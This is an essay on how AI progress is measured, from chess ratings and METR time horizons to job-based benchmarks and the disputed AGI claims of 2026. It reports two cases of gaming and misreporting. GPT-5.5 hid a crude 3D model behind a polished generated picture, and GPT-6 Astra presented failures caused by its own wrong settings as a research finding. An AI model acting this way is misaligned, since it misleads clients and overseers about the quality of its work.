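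Moravec's ratings for chess programs rise from about 800 in 1956 to 2,700 in 1997, an average of 46 points a year. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* puts a novice at 800, an intermediate player at 1,700 and an expert at 2,300. The table below assumes that programs improved by the same amount every year and shows how they would have scored against an intermediate player and against a world champion rated 2,800.

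| Year | Program's rating | Score against an intermediate player | Score against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 800 | 0.6% | 0.001% |
| 1966 | 1,263 | 7% | 0.01% |
| 1976 | 1,727 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 1986 | 2,190 | 94% | 3% |
| 1997 | 2,700 | 99.7% | 36% |

Although the chess programs' ratings rose evenly, neither opponent would have seen even progress. The intermediate player would have gone from winning easily in 1966 to losing more often than not in 1976. The champion would have noticed almost no change for thirty years, then had a serious rival within the next eleven. In 1986, someone who judged the programs by their results against the champion would have said they had hardly started, even though they had covered about 70% of the distance by rating.

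Real progress was a little less regular. Belle, a Bell Labs machine, had a rating of about 2,250 in 1983, roughly 200 points ahead of the even line. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump larger than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the list begins at 1,631 with a small chess computer, about 600 points weaker than Belle was a year earlier. So even with a good scale, someone has to choose whether to track the best machine in the world or the best one people can buy.

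Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Chess programs' ratings had been climbing toward that level for decades, though the match felt sudden. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* adds that winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. It dates the point when programs overtook the best humans to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. A 51-point lead means an expected score of only 57%. By this measure, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human.

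### How METR measures a time horizon

Most useful work has no equivalent of a chess opponent. METR, which estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, measures difficulty by working time: a task is as hard as the time a skilled person needs to do it. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

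1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. They used 170, mostly in software and machine learning. Picking out the one file of a certain type from four names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
2. Time skilled people on them. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, and their attempts came to 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
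3. Have each model try each task about eight times, and count every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

 p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

 A computer chooses h and β, separately for each model, so that the curve matches the results as closely as possible.

5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is ½, so h is the time horizon.

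The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and its odds of success drop to a quarter each time the task gets five times as long (β ≈ 0.86):

| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
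| 25 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

This model's horizon at 80% reliability is 12 minutes, a fifth of its horizon at 50%. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Many employers would want better than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take far more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

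METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not, as readers often assume, how long the model works. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

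Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On a graph marked in hours, nearly every point before 2024 lies along the bottom, and then the line rises steeply. If each step on the axis is a doubling, the same points lie close to a straight line. Both graphs are accurate, but the second makes it much easier to see whether the growth rate has changed.

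### How far away a month of work is

In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes

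log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings,

which at 3.6 months each is between nine and ten months, or about September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated to a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The new date moves if one changes the assumptions:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | A month-long horizon in |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.6 | September 2027 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 3.8 | January 2028 |
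| 80% reliability, with a horizon five times shorter | 5.0 | May 2028 |
| 27 hours, doubling every 7 months | 2.6 | June 2028 |

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the growth rate wrong too.

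The one-hour horizon in 2025 and the 27-hour horizon in 2026 were measured on different tasks, so dividing one by the other isn't a reliable way to calculate the pace. That calculation gives 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than METR's estimate. An earlier revision shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same or nearly the same.

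Measurements are least certain for long tasks. In that enlarged set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing people is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

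Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative. Yet the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. Both the forecast and her later judgment of it may have been right, since the November tasks were harder, but the forecast is difficult to check because the test changed halfway through the year.

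### Tasks that a computer can score

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and a result that a computer can check. The people METR timed were also new to each task. When METR timed repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI agents did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 27-hour task would take someone familiar with the work about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

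Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for "messiness", based on factors such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends there were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. So far, this criticism casts more doubt on the length of the horizons METR reports than on their growth rate.

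The gap in level is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how well AI agents do the work that the company's own researchers give them. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 87% of three-hour tasks if it followed the curve in the table above. Results also varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of training-run monitoring jobs but failed on 75% of the complex programming for the software that runs finished models.

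Naam (2026) concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous graphs are badly misleading. His most dramatic comparison sets a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability against OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. But the 26.7 hours is somebody's conversion from another index, and it is about five times what METR's own November figure implies at 80%. When Naam compares the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 times. An 80% standard is also harsh for real work, because some requests are impossible or too vague to complete. If one in five were like that, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, however short the tasks. Naam has still found a real problem, because anyone who reads METR's graph as a measure of what an agent can do unaided in an office will expect far too much.

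In its November update, METR added tasks that need judgement. For instance, it asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated the newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

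A plausible reason for the difference is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Benchmarks also need answers that are easy to score, so the abilities that researchers can measure best are often the ones that developers can train best. Measured progress will therefore tend to be faster than progress in general.

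### One index from many tests

A benchmark is informative only while some models pass parts of it and fail others. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, using the approach of Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once.

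This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middling model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one, which places its capability 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard one's. A new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so it is 4.4 units ahead of the old model, even though the old model would have scored almost nothing on the hard benchmark and the new one nearly 100% on the easy one.

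Epoch AI rescales these units into points. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken over four months, but Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Astra. One model is weak evidence that the trend has sped up, though the result fits METR's finding that horizons are doubling faster than before.

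Lewis's objection applies to the index too. Its points are equal steps only if the assumed curve is right, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. A single number also can't show that a model is excellent at one thing and poor at another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested the two models at the top of its index on its own staff's work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

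Many of the tests also don't measure whether a model knows what it doesn't know. Suppose a model knows 60 of the answers on a test of 100 questions with four options each. It scores 60% if it leaves the rest blank, but 70% on average if it guesses. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had found a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. People who want to rely on a model's answers may care more about this difference than about several points on a capability index.

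### One model with two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on them, although it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The official harness didn't preserve the model's reasoning between moves. The score tripled when OpenAI preserved that reasoning and condensed the record whenever it grew too long.

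ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. It also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. At medium reasoning effort, its score with the standard harness fell to 38.6%, while with the other harness it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upward.

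*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly fair. The harness supplied the memory, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar memory in OpenAI's test and still scored lower than Astra. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies because all of them use it, while the higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do. A plot of progress has to use one or the other throughout, because switching from the standard score to the higher one would add 37 points without any change in the model.

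The score doesn't show how general the ability is. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives some support to that expectation. It reports near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

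### Problems nobody had solved

Somebody already knows the answer to every question on a mathematics benchmark. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so a model can't have memorised it. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was one of several such results in 2026:

- In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is out of practical reach, on the usual assumptions about computing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and said that the proof invents a completely new construction.
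- In November OpenAI released an AI proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, notes that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model wasn't repeating a common guess.
- Also in November, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Armstrong and Sotala had chosen in 2012 as an example of something nobody could put a date on.

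Some of the objections to benchmarks don't apply to these results. Mathematicians posed the problems long before anyone could have picked them to suit a language model, and a computer has checked several of the proofs step by step, which rules out a lucky guess. The proofs also show a level of ability that METR's method can't measure. Nobody can time a skilled person on the Riemann hypothesis, because for more than 150 years every skilled person who tried it failed.

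The number of open mathematical problems AI has solved is of little use for calculating a rate of progress. A company that tries a thousand problems and solves ten will announce the ten, and outsiders seldom learn about the others. Open problems also vary in difficulty, so twenty proofs in one year and ten the year before wouldn't mean AI had become twice as good. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about work that depends on judgement, because mathematics is the field where checking is easiest. Many mathematicians also object to treating their problems as a contest. But as evidence that AI can produce important new mathematics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be better than any benchmark score.

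## Tests of whether machines have reached human level

People do a wide variety of things moderately well, so a test of human-level AI has to cover many kinds of task and set a standard for each. A machine that can settle a famous conjecture might still run a hotel badly. Nils Nilsson proposed taking both the tasks and the standards from the labour market.

### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article for AI Magazine, Nilsson argued that if machines reached human level, they could do most of the work that people do for pay. He therefore suggested measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A machine either passes or fails Turing's imitation game, but scores on this employment test can rise gradually over decades. Researchers also don't have to agree on what intelligence is, because employers already judge whether people do their jobs acceptably.

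Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Inteligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture at Stanford, showed his students 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500. They fall into roughly three groups:

- Nine consist mostly of desk work or conversation: computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, financial examiner, geographer, receptionist, meeting planner, sales engineer and marriage counsellor.
- Eight are physical: roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker, home health aide, housekeeping cleaner, small-engine repairer, engine assembler and hand packer.
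- Five mainly require somebody to be there: library assistant, lodging manager, tour guide, security guard and retail salesperson.

A machine that did the nine desk jobs perfectly and nothing else would score 9 ÷ 22, or 41%. Weighting each job by the number of people who do it would change the score a lot, since the United States has about 1,500 geographers but more than three million retail salespeople.

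Nilsson argued for a single general system with extensive built-in abilities, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, much as an employer trains a new recruit. He didn't want researchers to raise the share of jobs machines can do by building one special-purpose machine after another. Covering his list of jobs would take more than 1,500 narrow programs like the expert system XCON.

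The share of jobs that machines can do is good evidence of human-level AI only if the same system can do many of them. Over half of American workers farmed in 1850 and fewer than 2% do now, largely because of tractors and other machinery. Machines would therefore score very well on a list of jobs from 1850 without being intelligent.

The test's main weakness is that jobs change. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of copying what people did. A dishwashing machine doesn't wash dishes the way a person does, and restaurants still employ someone to load it. Language models are already changing jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that clients were combining skills in new ways.

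This makes it hard to choose a list of jobs. If researchers update it every year, jobs that machines take over will drop off and jobs that machines can't do will make up more of what is left. The score could then stay low however much machines improved, which would be a version of the AI effect. A fixed list avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date as people's work changes.

### Tests based on paid work

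OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, applies Nilsson's idea to office work. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors, and nearly all of these occupations are done mainly on a computer. One task is to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human colleague's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

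Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that GDPval scores more than doubled between GPT-4o in spring 2024 and GPT-5 in summer 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten human professionals in about 71% of comparisons. If GDPval covered everything an office worker does, this result would mean that a machine was already at least as good as professionals at most office work.

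By contrast, the same model, GPT-5.2, did work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a share called the automation rate. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

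Both scores can be right, because the two tests cover different work. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at producing. The freelance projects include architecture, animation and audio, where a model has to use specialised software and check how the result looks or sounds. They also tend to be longer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake that would lead a client to reject the work.

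The automation rate has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. With only 240 projects, sampling error puts Fable 5's rate at roughly 12–21%. Some people quote 16.1%, but according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, that rate dates from when evaluators had judged only 218 of the projects.

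Part of the increase came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave each new model a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the model then revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the other models' limit and not far below the $200 a client would typically pay a person. These changes are reasonable ways to find out what a model can do, but they make the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved.

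The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent to judge the work. The agent had agreed with the human evaluators' overall rate on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and covered this up with an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator could discover this only by inspecting the 3D file, and an agent that struggles with the software is likely to skip that step. If AI judges share the weaknesses of AI workers, automatic grading will tend to make machines look closer to human level than they are.

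The agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, which limits how far METR's time horizons apply beyond software. They failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some projects that would take a person hours. Time horizons have summarized software work well, but a forecast of when AI will be able to do a month of programming is little help in predicting when it will be able to do a month of architecture.

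| Test | Work | Score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 |
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 71% | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| GDPx | Hard tasks in valuable fields | 12% | Best model, early November 2026 |

The top score in the table is from *APEX Benchmarks*, which was built by Mercor, a company that sells experts' services to AI companies. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that the model works in a simulated office containing many files it doesn't need, and that about 90% of the tasks require only a written answer. Such tasks again suit a language model.

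The lowest score is from a test that its creators made hard on purpose. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to choosing tasks by each industry's share of the economy, as GDPval does. They chose chip design, quantitative trading and nine other fields where they expect the best models to earn the most money, and left out government and real estate. Later in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, although it was bad at software engineering. Their choice of fields makes sense for comparing new models, but a score of 12% is almost no evidence about human level, since nearly everyone would fail to design a chip.

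### Epoch AI's attempt to replace its own staff

Scale AI chose freelance projects because they come with a clear brief. Most employees also have to work out what their colleagues need and notice when something has gone wrong. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho tried to test this directly by giving the best agents of early 2026 some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

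Epoch AI then extended the experiment to other staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

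*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's clean graphics.

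A score of 65% is further from success than it sounds. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, the employer insists on all ten, and the machine meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that requirements are independent, which real ones aren't, but it helps explain why models can be useful assistants for years while replacing hardly anyone, then take over a task quite suddenly. When a model improves from 65% to 90% on each requirement, most of its work still needs correction, but the next few percentage points make most of it acceptable.

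The average also leaves out a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it properly at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for finding out what models still can't do, but if Epoch removes every task that AI masters, no model will ever appear able to do the whole job.

In November Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The test covers a handful of tasks at one small research organisation, so it can't measure what share of all jobs these models could do. It is still good evidence against the claim that they can already replace office workers generally, because the tasks were ordinary and the models had the best set-up most employers could offer.

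### Work that needs a body

None of these tests involves physical work, which makes up more than a third of Nilsson's sample. Driving is the physical skill where machines have come furthest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

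Waymo's driving is well above an acceptable standard on the city streets it serves. But in November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A person would probably have understood that situation even without having seen it before. Waymo's cars are also the kind of special-purpose system that Nilsson warned against. They add to the share of work that machines can do, but they can't be taught a different job, such as packing boxes.

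Housework is harder to automate than driving because homes differ more than roads do and nearly every chore involves handling objects. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee maker, the mugs and the coffee, and work out how to use them. *AI: how close are we?*, a Foresight Institute post written when PR2 was one of the best research robots, doubted that any robot could come close to passing, let alone do all of Nilsson's jobs. The post predicted that robots would become usable in another ten years and skilful ten years after that. PR2 came out in 2010, so those dates would be about 2020 and 2030.

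The first of those dates was too early. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses they had not encountered in training, though they did not always succeed. That October, another company, 1X, began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. If Neo had not yet learned a chore, its owner could let a 1X employee guide it remotely. Robots are improving, but they are still much further from replacing housekeepers than language models are from replacing proofreaders.

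Nilsson's 2008 lecture includes a humorous chart of AI's progress, which he credits to Peter Hart. The age of the person AI can match falls over time, from a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and finally to a ten-year-old child at an unknown date. An employment test that left out physical jobs would miss much of what a ten-year-old can do.

### Batteries of mental tests

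Researchers can test the mental abilities that people use in jobs instead of the jobs themselves. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate. It divides human thinking into ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

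| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 could not store any new long-term memories. The network was unchanged after each conversation, so the model could not get better at a job by doing it for six months. A new employee who forgot everything overnight would be nearly useless, however well read. Yet this failure takes only 10 points out of 100 off GPT-5's total when the scores are added, whereas multiplying them would give zero. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article mentions a method between these extremes, which penalises uneven abilities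 and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

The battery also has a low ceiling in some areas. Its standard is a well-educated adult, so GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and the proofs of 2026 would add no points. A newer model can gain points only where GPT-5 was weak, so the total will reflect memory and vision more than the abilities that developers have improved most.

Davis's more basic objection is that psychologists designed their tests to distinguish people from one another. Such tests are especially likely to leave out abilities that every healthy adult has, because questions that everyone answers correctly are useless for comparing people. Someone who can define rare words almost certainly knows that a cup falls when you let go of it, so nobody needs to ask. But a machine may define the words correctly and still get the question about the cup wrong.

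*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids a single pass mark. It rates how well a system performs against skilled adults:

- Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: better than 90% of them.
- Virtuoso: better than 99% of them.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Levels of AGI," a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates narrow and general AI systems separately, on levels from emerging to superhuman. It rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as an emerging general one. To reach a given level of general AI, a system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework helps people say what they mean, but it doesn't list the tasks, so a model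 could count as competent if an evaluator uses GDPval but not if they use the Remote Labor Index.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up a list of tasks in December 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Follow the plot of a new film, including when to laugh, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing anything.
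4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize on the same terms.
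10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. AI has made substantial progress on some of the tasks. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 come close to completing the last task, and some of the theorems are plausible candidates for the ninth, though there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty of the sequel, released in 2026, it wins 35%, compared with about 95% for the best human players. This performance may still be enough for the video game task, which requires only the basics.

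The prize-winning books and screenplays are much harder to judge, and hardly anyone could write either. Since a machine can fail only two of the ten tasks, it must complete at least one of the three that call for prize-winning work. Passing would be impressive evidence of AGI, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but failing wouldn't show that a machine is below human level, because nearly everyone would fail too.

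### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people would look back on this time, and perhaps on this model, as the moment when AGI arrived. He emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets often faster than any person. But he also acknowledged, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing".

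Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious and wrote, "AGI has arrived." Neither man gave a definition or a test. Both had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop *A Definition of AGI* but then judged Astra by the ten tasks from his bet. The accusation is weak, since the bet is ten months older than the definition. But Forrester is right that several of the tasks sound more like tests of superintelligence.

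Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure that Astra fails at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but such failures would show only that Astra lacks some human abilities. People disagree partly about whether a machine needs all of them to count as human-level.

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs the main research conference on AGI, compared the system's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Astra had excellent scores on some benchmarks and middling ones on others, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Several of the proposed tests had not been run on Astra.

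The AGI Society also distinguishes a company's abilities from a model's. OpenAI had announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow within days of Brockman's remarks. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't support a claim that Astra itself is AGI.

People who had thought about AGI for much longer than Huang disagreed too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's explanation that a model has to learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word, so mastering language gives it access to everything people can describe in words. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task.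 In humans, reasoning can be separated from language, since people who lose their language after an injury can often still do mathematics or play chess. But he thinks the two can't be cleanly separated in language models, and that models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

His claim about range has held up well, because models have kept gaining new abilities without a change in their basic design. It isn't a claim that the models of 2023 had reached human level.

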